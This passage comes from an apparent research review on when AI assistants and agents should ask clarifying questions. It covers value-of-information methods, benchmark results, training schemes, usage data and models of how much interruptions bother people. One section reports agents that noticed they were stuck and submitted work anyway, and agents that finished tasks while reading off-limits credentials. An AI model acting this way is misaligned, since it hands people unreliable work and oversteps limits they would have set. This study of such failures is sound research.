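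Suppose the highest weight is 0.5 and an answer now would score 0.5. An answer given after a reply to a question or after a correction would score 0.8, minus 0.1 for the question or correction. If the first answer is final, acting is worth 0.5 and asking is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the assistant should ask. If the user can correct the first answer, acting is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.85. The user could also correct an answer given after a question, but if the reply raises the highest weight to 0.9, this adds only 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Asking is then worth 0.77, so the assistant should answer first.

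The formula uses the same estimated chance of a correction for every answer. This is crude, because an answer that covers two interpretations would need correcting less often than an answer that covers one.

### Answering ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions. For example, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" is ambiguous because there are several versions of the film. GPT-4o-mini played a user with one interpretation in mind and also scored the final answer from 0 to 1.

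The table shows results with Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant. ReAct is a widely used prompt that has the model write a line of reasoning and then either ask or answer. The information-gain version of REVOIR uses the same interpretations and penalties for asking, but is designed to make the weights more certain rather than to improve the answer. "Clarifications" counts both questions and corrections.

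| Method | Questions, first answer final | Score | Clarifications, user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| Certainty threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 11.86 | 0.541 |
| Information-gain version | 1.96 | 0.526 | 3.63 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 2.24 | 0.564 |
| Model sees the right answer | 0 | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 |

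ReAct scored slightly higher than REVOIR in both settings but asked about twice as many clarifying questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, however, ReAct rarely asked any, and REVOIR gave better answers than every version of ReAct.

The information-gain version is the closest comparison because it differs from REVOIR only in its aim. It kept asking questions after its answers had stopped improving. When the first answer was final and the limits on message length were loosest, it asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.536, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.553. When users could correct answers, its best score was higher than REVOIR's (0.577 compared with 0.569), but it needed 6.9 clarifications to reach that score, while REVOIR needed 3.6 to reach its own. Judging questions by their value therefore reduced the number of questions more clearly than it improved the answers.

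Allowing corrections made REVOIR ask fewer questions, as the formula predicts. The average fell from 1.94 to 1.00 in the setting shown in the table, but users also made 1.25 corrections on average, so they were not interrupted less overall. The total did fall when longer messages were allowed, from 5.6 to 3.9 at the most generous limits. The other methods didn't ask fewer questions when users could make corrections.

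Unusually, this experiment penalized messages only for length beyond a word limit, in proportion to the excess. In the table, the limit was 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. Short questions therefore incurred no length penalty, however many the assistant had already asked, and REVOIR stopped mainly because it predicted no further improvement. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also subtracted a fixed penalty for each clarification from the results afterwards. With the best setting for each method, REVOIR had the best score once this fixed penalty exceeded 0.008 points if the first answer was final, or 0.002 points if corrections were allowed.

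### Learning how someone likes breakfast

The second test, ADAPT, is a simulated household in which an assistant prepares breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. The score is the percentage of these preferences that the assistant satisfies. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other assistants could ask along the way. All of them used Llama-3.1-70B.

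The researchers divided the simulated people into a known group and a new group. The fine-tuned assistant had trained on the known group. One version of REVOIR received the known group's preferences as examples, and another received none.

| Assistant | Known people | New people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask questions | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
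| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR with examples satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences and asked roughly a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned assistant, which satisfied about 44%. The result for new people is the fairer comparison, because the examples for known people included their own preferences.

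Much of the gain came from how REVOIR represented its belief. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version weighed six complete sets of preferences and, without examples, scored 33% to 36%, about the same as ReAct. Ten yes-or-no preferences can combine in 1,024 ways, so six sets are unlikely to include the right one. With separate probabilities, the assistant can learn that someone avoids dairy without guessing the other nine preferences.

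Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not run the information-gain version on this task, so the results show that the whole method works well, but not how much calculating the value of questions contributes. Because the penalty for each question was only 0.0005 points, the test also provides little evidence about assistants working for people who dislike interruptions.

### Why more reasoning led to fewer questions

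Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether a model that reasons at length before it replies will notice ambiguity without a separate program. They ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to very high. Above the low level, the model asked very few questions. As effort increased, its answers improved only a little, and not at every step. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends.

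The researchers think the models used the extra reasoning to write a better answer, not to consider whether a question would help. The results fit this explanation, but asking less is not always a mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking questions when it knew that users could correct it, which may be sensible if corrections are easy.

A model can also avoid asking a clarifying question by covering several interpretations in one answer. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had to answer the question about Santa without asking anything, it listed the actors from four versions of the film. When the model used some reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than all the methods that asked questions. Like the flexible ticket that suits a trip to either city, such an answer reduces the value of asking.

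The scoring may have overstated how well this strategy works, because it did not penalize length or irrelevant details. Four complete travel plans take much longer to read than a list of four actors, and an assistant can't book all four. The result for reasoning effort comes from one set of factual questions and three smaller models, so it may not hold for stronger models or for tasks with irreversible actions.

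### When one model does every job

In both methods, the same language model proposes the interpretations, writes the questions, predicts the replies and estimates how much they would help. Its mistakes can therefore reinforce each other. If all five interpretations of the Santa question concern the 1947 film, every simulated user will mean that film, so asking which version the user means will seem pointless. In the experiments with REVOIR, a different model played the real user and scored the answers. This makes the final results more trustworthy but doesn't correct the assistant's own estimates.

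Grand and colleagues tested one of these jobs separately, using questions that people had asked in Battleship. The models saw the whole board, so they only had to work out the correct answer. Their accuracy ranged from 52.5%, close to chance, to 92.8%, compared with 92.5% for people. Having the models write a short program before answering raised their average accuracy by 14.7 percentage points. Questions that depended on earlier conversation, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?", were harder for models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72.8% on simple questions to 60.4% on these, while people's accuracy hardly changed. Predicting what a principal would say about an unwritten preference is probably harder still, and a model can't write a program to compute the answer.

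The assistant must also be able to use the reply. The proof that free information never hurts on average relies on the assistant being able to fall back on the action it would have taken without it. An assistant that writes a new answer after every reply may simply write a worse one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for this case. Suppose scores range over an interval of width D, and each new answer has a probability of at most δ of falling more than ε below the best possible one. If the assistant writes K answers independently and picks the one with the highest expected score, its average shortfall is at most

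ε + (D − ε) × δ^K

For example, if D is 1, ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.3, the shortfall with one answer could be as large as 0.335. The guarantee then covers only questions that would improve the best possible answer by more than that. With three answers, the limit falls to 0.076. In the question-answering test, REVOIR wrote only one answer at a time to save computation, so it had the weakest form of this guarantee.

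These calculations take computing time. With Llama-3.1-8B, ReAct used about 2,600 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, while REVOIR used between 10,600 and 21,500. When the researchers ran ReAct 20 times at each step and took a majority vote on whether to ask, it scored slightly higher than REVOIR's best, 0.564 compared with 0.553, but used 73,900 tokens. Kobalczyk and colleagues argue that the cost of computing is negligible compared with the value of a person's answer and will fall. That is reasonable for a diagnosis but less so for a quick factual question, where the user has to wait while the assistant decides whether to ask.

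Looking further ahead would multiply these calculations. REVOIR simulates 25 replies for one step. If it proposed five more questions after each reply and simulated five replies to each question, a second step would add 625 replies. Both methods therefore stop at one step. Hu and colleagues also limited their trees to three steps to reduce computation, and found that a single step worked well on their tasks.

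### Simulated users and real ones

No real person asked for help or answered a question in the experiments with these two methods. To make the simulated user less ideal, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had it dismiss 20% of clarifying questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR's internal model of the user did not include this behavior, but REVOIR still gave the best answers with both Llama models when the first answer was final. When the user could make corrections, REVOIR with the smaller model came within 0.004 points of the information-gain version and asked about half as many questions.

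When the share of dismissive replies was raised as high as 90% in tests with the smaller model, REVOIR and its information-gain version held up, but ReAct's answers got worse. Dismissive replies contain no information, but they aren't misleading. A user who misunderstands a question and confidently gives the wrong answer would be a harder test.

The researchers also asked nine people from their university to read recorded conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The participants agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. They accepted 64 of the 71 answers that the simulated user had accepted, but agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. Real users might therefore make fewer corrections than the simulated one, either because they are more lenient or because they don't notice the error. Six of the ten answers that only the participants accepted conflicted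 with what the user was supposed to have meant. If an assistant acts first and waits for a correction, such mistakes would go uncorrected.

In a second task, people compared pairs of final answers. They saw no difference in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher automatic score 41 times (72%), which is better than chance. But many of the differences between methods in the question-answering test are only 0.01 or 0.02 points. Users might not notice differences that small, but they would notice being asked two questions instead of four.

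## Do today's assistants ask when they should, and can they be trained to?

REVOIR and similar methods calculate for a language model whether a question is worth asking. Most assistants decide without such a method. Researchers test these decisions by removing details from a task the assistant can do and letting it ask for them. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and found that models struggled to tell incomplete instructions from complete ones.

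Newer models can still behave as if every request were complete. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B was tested on two sets of vague requests without being told to ask questions. It asked one for 1.6% of the requests in one set and 2.0% in the other. Two people who judged 50 requests from each set thought that at least 96% needed a question, but unlike the model, they saw the complete version of each request and knew what was missing.

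### How much an answer helps

Pu, Lee and colleagues (*LHAW*, 2026) took tasks from three existing sets: office work in a simulated company, repairs to real software, and jobs that combine several online tools. They removed one or two details from each instruction, such as the goal, a limit or the location of a file. The agent could ask a simulated user questions, but the user answered only those about a missing detail.

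The table shows the share of tasks that each agent solved at least once in three attempts.

| Tasks and model | Attempts with a question | Complete instructions | Details missing, no user | Details missing, user available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Online tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 87% | 39% | 71% |
| Online tools, Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 93% | 44% | 65% |
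| Office work, GPT-5.2 | 87% | 62% | 34% | 40% |
| Office work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 54% | 29% | 35% |
| Office work, Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 69% | 32% | 36% |
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | 81% | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| Software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 87% | 73% | 72% |

In software repair, GPT-5.2 asked often and recovered all the performance it had lost, while the other two models asked rarely or never and gained nothing. Asking helped much less on office tasks, where GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts and gained about six points. The ideal rate of asking is below 100%, because agents reliably worked out the missing detail on their own in 70 of the 285 incomplete tasks.

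How often a model asks also depends on the setup it runs in. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran the same three models on incomplete tasks from the same simulated company. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, all well below the rates Pu and colleagues measured.

How often an assistant asks probably depends partly on its harness, the software that gives the model its context and runs its tools. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in each of four harnesses. On incomplete tasks, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The averages varied more across harnesses than across models, so a model's asking rate means little without a description of the setup.

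### Gaps that the agent does not notice

People tend to leave out what seems obvious to them (*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, 2026). They may also not know what to specify. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a long report. They compared 203 first questions with the junior researchers' final versions, written after seeing an answer. In 176 cases, the first version lacked something the final one contained, most often the scope (such as a period or a population) or the correct technical term.

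Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from standard research questions and gave the incomplete questions to three agents. They sorted the responses by whether the agent asked for the missing information, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing the gap. The last group was the largest for every agent. Reports on incomplete questions covered less of what the complete question called for, but their citations supported their claims about as well as those in reports on the complete questions. The reader therefore gets a well-sourced answer to a slightly different question, with no sign in the report that this has happened.

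Unstated rules are even easier to miss. Huang and colleagues removed the goal, the context or the constraints from 48 tasks. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and followed the original constraints, such as not reading off-limits credentials.

| What was missing | Finished | Succeeded | Estimated success if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
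| Goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as the data source | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent without a goal soon gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but an agent without the constraints can finish its work without seeing any sign that a rule exists. The test is harsh because nobody can follow a rule they have never heard of, though a careful employee might still ask before opening a file of passwords. The last column is an estimate because nobody answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the agent's average result on the complete task, which assumes that the answer would have supplied everything missing.

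An assistant can't see some gaps in a task until it starts work. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in each of the 300 programming and database tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. One database task asks about "quick pit stops" in motor racing, but no source defines how short a quick stop is. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had only the task description. An assistant that asks all its questions at the start will miss many of the gaps that matter.

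| Model | Database tasks solved, all details given | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Programming tasks solved, all details given | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

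These falls are so steep partly because the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and because the agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 14% of the time. Real requests will usually be less demanding. Still, all four models had the skill to do most of the tasks and a tool for asking, but they rarely combined the two.

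Trinh and colleagues suggest that models ask fewer clarifying questions in programming because they know so much about it. There is nearly always a common way to do a task, and the model uses it without checking whether this principal wants it done that way.

### Noticing the gap and guessing anyway

An agent can also realize that something is missing and carry on anyway. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to help them read the reasoning behind more than 3,600 failures. Most of the two GPT models' failures came from false beliefs they never questioned. By contrast, in 45% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures classed as alignment problems, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

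The research agents in Wen and colleagues' study did something similar but more openly. When they noticed a gap, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking. In three of four conditions, their answers lost more quality than those of agents that noticed nothing. Stating an assumption probably did not cause the loss, because agents are more likely to notice large gaps, and large gaps do more harm. But it did not undo the loss either. A stated assumption helps a user who can easily correct it, which is harder when the agent would have to repeat a long search.

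*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) directly measured the link between uncertainty and asking in a task where a helper tells the model which piece to place. The models asked more often when they were less certain which piece was right, but the link was too weak to produce many questions. GPT-5.5 asked in only 6.2% of turns with images and 8.8% of turns with text.

A sentence in the instructions can shift this balance. Pu and colleagues varied the information Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about the user across 300 runs on the incomplete tasks with online tools.

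| What the agent was told | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain in average score over having no user |
|---|---|---|
| The user is very busy, so interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing about the user's time | 186 | 23.3 points |
| The user is waiting to answer, so do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |

The agent asked fewer questions when time was short, as it should. The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points and the next 80 added only 2.3, so the questions it dropped first tended to be the less useful ones.

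### Asking about the wrong thing

*QuestBench* (2025) tests only whether a model can choose the right question. Each problem lacks exactly one fact, and the model has to pick the question that would supply it. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, chose correctly on 98% and 91% of problems in two sets of school mathematics, but on only 50% of logic puzzles and 42% of planning problems. The missing number in a short arithmetic problem is easy to spot, but working out which unknown fact would settle a logic puzzle can take as much reasoning as solving it.

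Recent models still have this problem. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web browser tasks. A language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who put each task in their own words and left out some requirements. On average, agents met 69% of the requirements when given the original instructions and 44% when given the users' versions.

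The agents could ask up to five questions per task, but asked only 609 in 3,330 runs. Just 24% of those questions were about something the user had left out. Li and colleagues then forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. Its score on the users' versions did not improve (43.4% before, 42.1% after). On actions such as sending an email or booking a stay, its score with the original, complete instructions fell from 58% to 47%, because the simulated user replied with constraints that were not part of the task. The drop illustrates how an unnecessary question can hurt performance, though part of it may reflect the scoring, which still followed the original instructions.

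Better questions would have recovered only part of the loss. In 60% of the cases where an agent scored lower than it did with the original instructions, the agent used what the user said but still made a mistake. Only 17% of the cases were due solely to requirements that the user never mentioned. This share was 23% for the simulated older users and 6% for the experts, so the people who explain least have the most to gain from an assistant that asks good questions.

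Some agents ask too much. Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in agents' questions, and it found unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that contained a question. The most common fault across all models was a poorly formed question, often several questions combined into one. In *HiL-Bench*, only 26% of the questions that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about programming tasks were about a planted gap. The simulated human answered all the others with "irrelevant question", whereas a real colleague might have guessed what information the agent needed.

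### Why training favors an immediate answer

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) notes that language models learn mainly to answer questions, not to judge when to ask them. In one stage of training, people compare two replies to the same request, and the model is trained to write more replies like the ones they prefer. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) suspect that the problem begins at this stage, because raters judge each reply only by the conversation up to that point.

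Suppose a principal asks an assistant to plan a weekend trip and could mean Lisbon or Oslo. One reply is a complete plan for Lisbon, and the other is "Lisbon or Oslo?" A rater who happens to think of Lisbon will see a finished plan next to a question, and won't credit the question for the excellent plan that would have followed it, because the rater never sees that plan.

Automatic scoring can have the same effect. Many agents train on tasks where a program checks the result, and Trinh and colleagues point out that a lucky guess then gets as much credit as a careful question. If the task provides nobody to answer, a model that guesses between two equally likely readings gets half the reward on average, while one that stops to ask gets nothing.

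### Rewarding a question for what follows

The remedy is to score a reply by how the conversation turns out. Zhang, Knox and Choi do this with simulated later turns. In outline, the method works as follows:

1. Take an ambiguous request and list its possible meanings, each with its own correct answer.
2. Have the model write several replies, some of which answer at once and some of which ask.
3. For each question, simulate the reply of a user with each meaning in mind, and let the model answer again.
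4. Score the final answers against what each user wanted, and average the scores.
5. Use these averages to decide which first reply was better, and train the model to prefer it.

If the score also subtracts a penalty for each question, the model learns to ask about the trip when both cities are equally likely, and to answer at once when nearly all users who make this request want Lisbon. The training signal is then an estimate of the value of information, computed during training rather than during the conversation.

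*STaR-GATE*, by Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), had already applied the idea to personal preferences. A model questions a simulated person whose preferences it is not given. A second model, which is given them, writes an ideal answer to the person's request. The method trains the first model on the questions that make this ideal answer more likely, then repeats the process. *CollabLLM* (2025) extends the reward to the rest of the conversation, so it can also favor helpful behavior other than asking questions.

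Nguyen-Hien and colleagues identify two limits of such methods. The methods typically assume that a question burdens every user equally, and some end the conversation once the assistant has answered, so the model cannot learn that it can sometimes answer first and let the user correct it. Training is also not always better than other approaches. On the breakfast task, REVOIR satisfied more preferences than a model fine-tuned to ask, and it asked far fewer questions.

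Trinh and colleagues reward the questions themselves. Their agent earns 0.3 points for each question about a planted gap and loses 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end it also earns the share of gaps it has uncovered. In a task with four gaps, an agent that asks three good questions and two useless ones scores

3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45

An agent that never asks scores 0. One that finds all four gaps by asking 50 questions scores 1.2 − 4.6 + 1 = −2.4, so an agent can't succeed by asking about everything.

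Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 new ones, separately for databases and programming. In both areas, training led it to find more of the gaps planted in the tasks, ask fewer irrelevant questions and solve more tasks. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about programming, and vice versa, although the gains were smaller than from training in the same area. The researchers conclude that the model had learned a general skill of detecting doubts it could not settle alone. That conclusion may be too strong, because both areas used the same kinds of gaps, the same tool for asking and the same simulated human. The model may partly have learned to expect a gap in every task, though many ordinary requests have none.

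Tests that mix complete and incomplete instructions can detect this. *CLEAT* (2026), another training method, produced an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of incomplete instructions, the highest rate among the methods compared. It chose correctly between asking and answering in 83.95% of all cases. Because this average is below its score on incomplete instructions, it must have asked needlessly on more than 16% of complete ones. Other methods asked nearly as often on incomplete instructions but were much less accurate overall, so a high rate of asking alone does not show that training has worked.

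### What developers say and measure

Developers' rules largely let the model decide when to ask. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version of its rules for models in 2024, lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviors. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) links questions to risk, using the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". Anthropic takes a similar approach to conduct in general in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), mostly favoring good judgment over strict rules.

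The largest set of usage data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew with task complexity. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

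| Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one in eight of Claude's stops was to clarify a vague request, although asking the user to choose between approaches can also reveal what they want. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or correct it (32% of interruptions). A question from Claude might have helped in some of those cases.

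Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needlessly, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks. Claude itself also classified the reasons for stopping, and the data end in early 2026, several models ago. Usage data can also miss questions that Claude should have asked. In their benchmark, Trinh and colleagues could count the questions an agent failed to ask because they had created the gaps themselves, but if Claude guesses wrong in a real session and the user doesn't notice, the log records only a task completed without interruption.

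## What do questions cost the person who answers them?

An assistant that asks more questions will usually guess wrong less often, but someone has to stop and answer them. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out twelve principles for software that sometimes acts on its own. One is to resolve important doubts by asking the user, while considering "the costs of potentially bothering a user needlessly".

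### Asking, acting or keeping quiet

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The best choice depends on how good each outcome is for the user. Suppose the outcomes have these values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

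| LookOut's choice | User wants a meeting | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the user wants a meeting. Doing nothing is worth 1 − p, asking is worth 0.7 + 0.2p, and opening the calendar is worth p, so asking is best when p is between 25% and 87.5%. If the user is concentrating on other work, a needless question might be worth 0.4 instead of 0.7, and asking would then be best only when p is between 40% and 80%.

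LookOut also waited longer to offer help when a message was long, because users spent more time on long messages before they wanted the calendar. If the user ignored a question, LookOut displayed an apology and disappeared.

### Bother that builds up

These thresholds treat each message separately, but a fifth question in ten minutes is more annoying than a first. Michael Fleming and Robin Cohen included this in a model of "bother cost", which Jung (2010), in *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users*, describes. The model first adds up the bother so far:

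B = Σ c × β^t

Here c is how bothersome each question was, t is the time since the assistant asked it, and β is a number below 1 that makes old questions count less. The sum includes the question under consideration, whose charge is then

(10 − w) + (1 − α^B) ÷ (1 − α), with α = 1.26 − 0.05w

where w is the user's willingness to answer, from 0 to 10. The table shows the charge when the assistant asks questions in quick succession and each has c = 1.

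| Question | Very willing user (w = 10) | Moderately willing user (w = 5) | Very unwilling user (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| Second | 1.8 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| Fifth | 3.1 | 10.1 | 18.4 |
| Tenth | 3.9 | 15.5 | 44.9 |

Each question burdens the user more than the one before, but the increases get much larger only for unwilling users. For the most willing users, the burden levels off at about 4.2.

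A later version by Michael Cheng also accounts for what the person is doing. An easy, medium or hard question starts with a burden score of 5, 10 or 20. The model multiplies this score by 0.75 for a relaxed person or 1.25 for a busy one, and by 0.5 for a willing person or 2 for an unwilling one. It then adds an amount for earlier questions. If a medium question comes two time units after another medium question, the total is about 8.6 for someone relaxed and willing, but 38.7 for someone busy and unwilling. Cheng suggested these values rather than measuring them. Jung tested an extended version in simulated emergency rooms.

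### What a question takes

A question can take time to read and answer, break the person's concentration, delay the task, reveal something private and damage trust. Researchers have measured some of these effects much better than others.

The simplest way to measure the effort of reading and answering questions is to count them, but this treats a clear, necessary question the same as a confusing, pointless one. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives each question a penalty of one unit, plus up to one for reading effort and up to one for avoidability. A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. A language model rates each question's readability out of 20 and its value out of 10. A question rated 18 for readability and 9 for value has a penalty of 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 units. One rated 8 and 2 has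 a penalty of 1 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.4 units, twice as much.

In a test of this measure, people compared conversations with the same number of questions. When they thought one took more effort, it also scored higher on the measure 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

An interruption also takes time after the person has answered, because they have to return to what they were doing. Researchers call this time the resumption lag, and it depends partly on where in the task the interruption comes. Researchers have also asked people how much they would pay to avoid a particular interruption.

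Delay needs its own cost because an answer that takes little time to give may still arrive late. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) assigns separate costs to notifying the person, to their answer and to each period the task remains unfinished. Suppose a notification costs 1, an answer 2 and each hour of delay 0.5. If the person replies after six hours, the total cost is 6, and delay accounts for 3 of it.

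An agent can limit the delay by planning what to do if nobody replies. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* calls such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. For example, an agent rescheduling a meeting might ask the team leader, ask the presenter if the leader doesn't reply in time, and choose a time itself if neither replies.

The burden of disclosing private information is harder to quantify. "Is this trip for medical treatment?" takes a second to answer, so a penalty based on reading effort would be tiny, but the traveler may not want to say. Neither the bother-cost models nor the measure by Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues has a separate term for disclosure. The bother-cost models also let the penalty fade with time, which would be wrong for disclosure because the assistant still knows the answer after the annoyance has passed.

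### When people choose to ask

Like an assistant, a person who receives an unclear request must decide whether to act on it or ask for clarification. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on when people ask.

In the first, 125 people read about situations such as a customer walking into a bar and asking, "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, only one kind of drink, such as soft drinks or cocktails, or ask what the customer wanted. The menu had either four or eight drinks. Customers were either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one of them. Each participant saw all four combinations.

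With eight drinks, people asked more often when the customer's taste was uncertain (log-odds effect 1.58, 95% credible interval 0.75 to 2.48). With four drinks, uncertainty had no clear effect on how often they asked (−0.21, interval −0.99 to 0.58), and they listed all the drinks more often instead. Uncertainty therefore led to more questions mainly when the alternative was a long list.

The second experiment used requests for action. For example, a friend says, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. The 120 participants rated how likely they were to take each possible action, from 0 to 100. Some mistakes were trivial, such as opening the wrong cabinet, and others were serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

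| Change in the situation | Rating for asking | Rating for acting directly |
|---|---|---|
| From no uncertainty to low uncertainty | +19.9 | −25.9 |
| From low to high uncertainty | +0.03 | −7.9 |
| From trivial to serious mistakes | +4.5 | −6.6 |

Ratings for asking rose once there was any doubt, but more doubt did not raise them further. Ratings for acting kept falling, though this may be partly due to how the ratings worked, since someone who would always open a cabinet at random has to divide that likelihood among more cabinets. Serious mistakes had a small effect on asking, with an interval from 0.4 to 8.5. The first doubt raised ratings for asking by about the same amount whether mistakes were serious (21.2) or trivial (18.6), so the clearest evidence that uncertainty and the seriousness of mistakes interact comes from the bar.

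Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the bar results with expected regret, the average loss from acting now instead of with full information. In their model, listing the right kind of drink is worth 1, listing the wrong kind is worth 0, and listing everything is worth 1 − δ, where δ is the burden of the full list. If the less likely kind has probability ε, listing the other kind has an expected regret of ε, and listing everything has a regret of δ. The best answer has the smaller of these two regrets, so the probability of asking is

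P(ask) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−τ × (min(ε, δ) − c)))

Here c is the regret at which people ask half the time, and τ sets how sharply asking increases around that point. The researchers estimated all these numbers from people's choices, with averages of 3.60 for τ and 0.18 for c. Putting the average estimates into the formula gives these approximate predictions:

| Situation | ε | δ | Regret of best answer | Probability of asking |
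|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight drinks, taste uncertain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Eight drinks, taste nearly certain | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 49% |
| Four drinks, taste uncertain | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |
| Four drinks, taste nearly certain | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 44% |

With a short menu, listing everything is so easy that the customer's taste hardly matters. The model fitted the rate of asking well, with a posterior predictive p-value of 0.48 (a value near 0 means a poor fit), but it fitted the full set of answers poorly (0.003), partly because people favored whichever kind of drink the story mentioned last. It still predicted the data better than versions that left out the burden of the list or the uncertainty about taste.

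The number c could represent the cost of asking, but Tsvilodub and colleagues never varied how easy it was to ask. Their experiments show how people respond to the cost of the alternatives. They also note that asking can harm the asker socially, for example by making them seem incompetent to a superior.

### What being asked does to people

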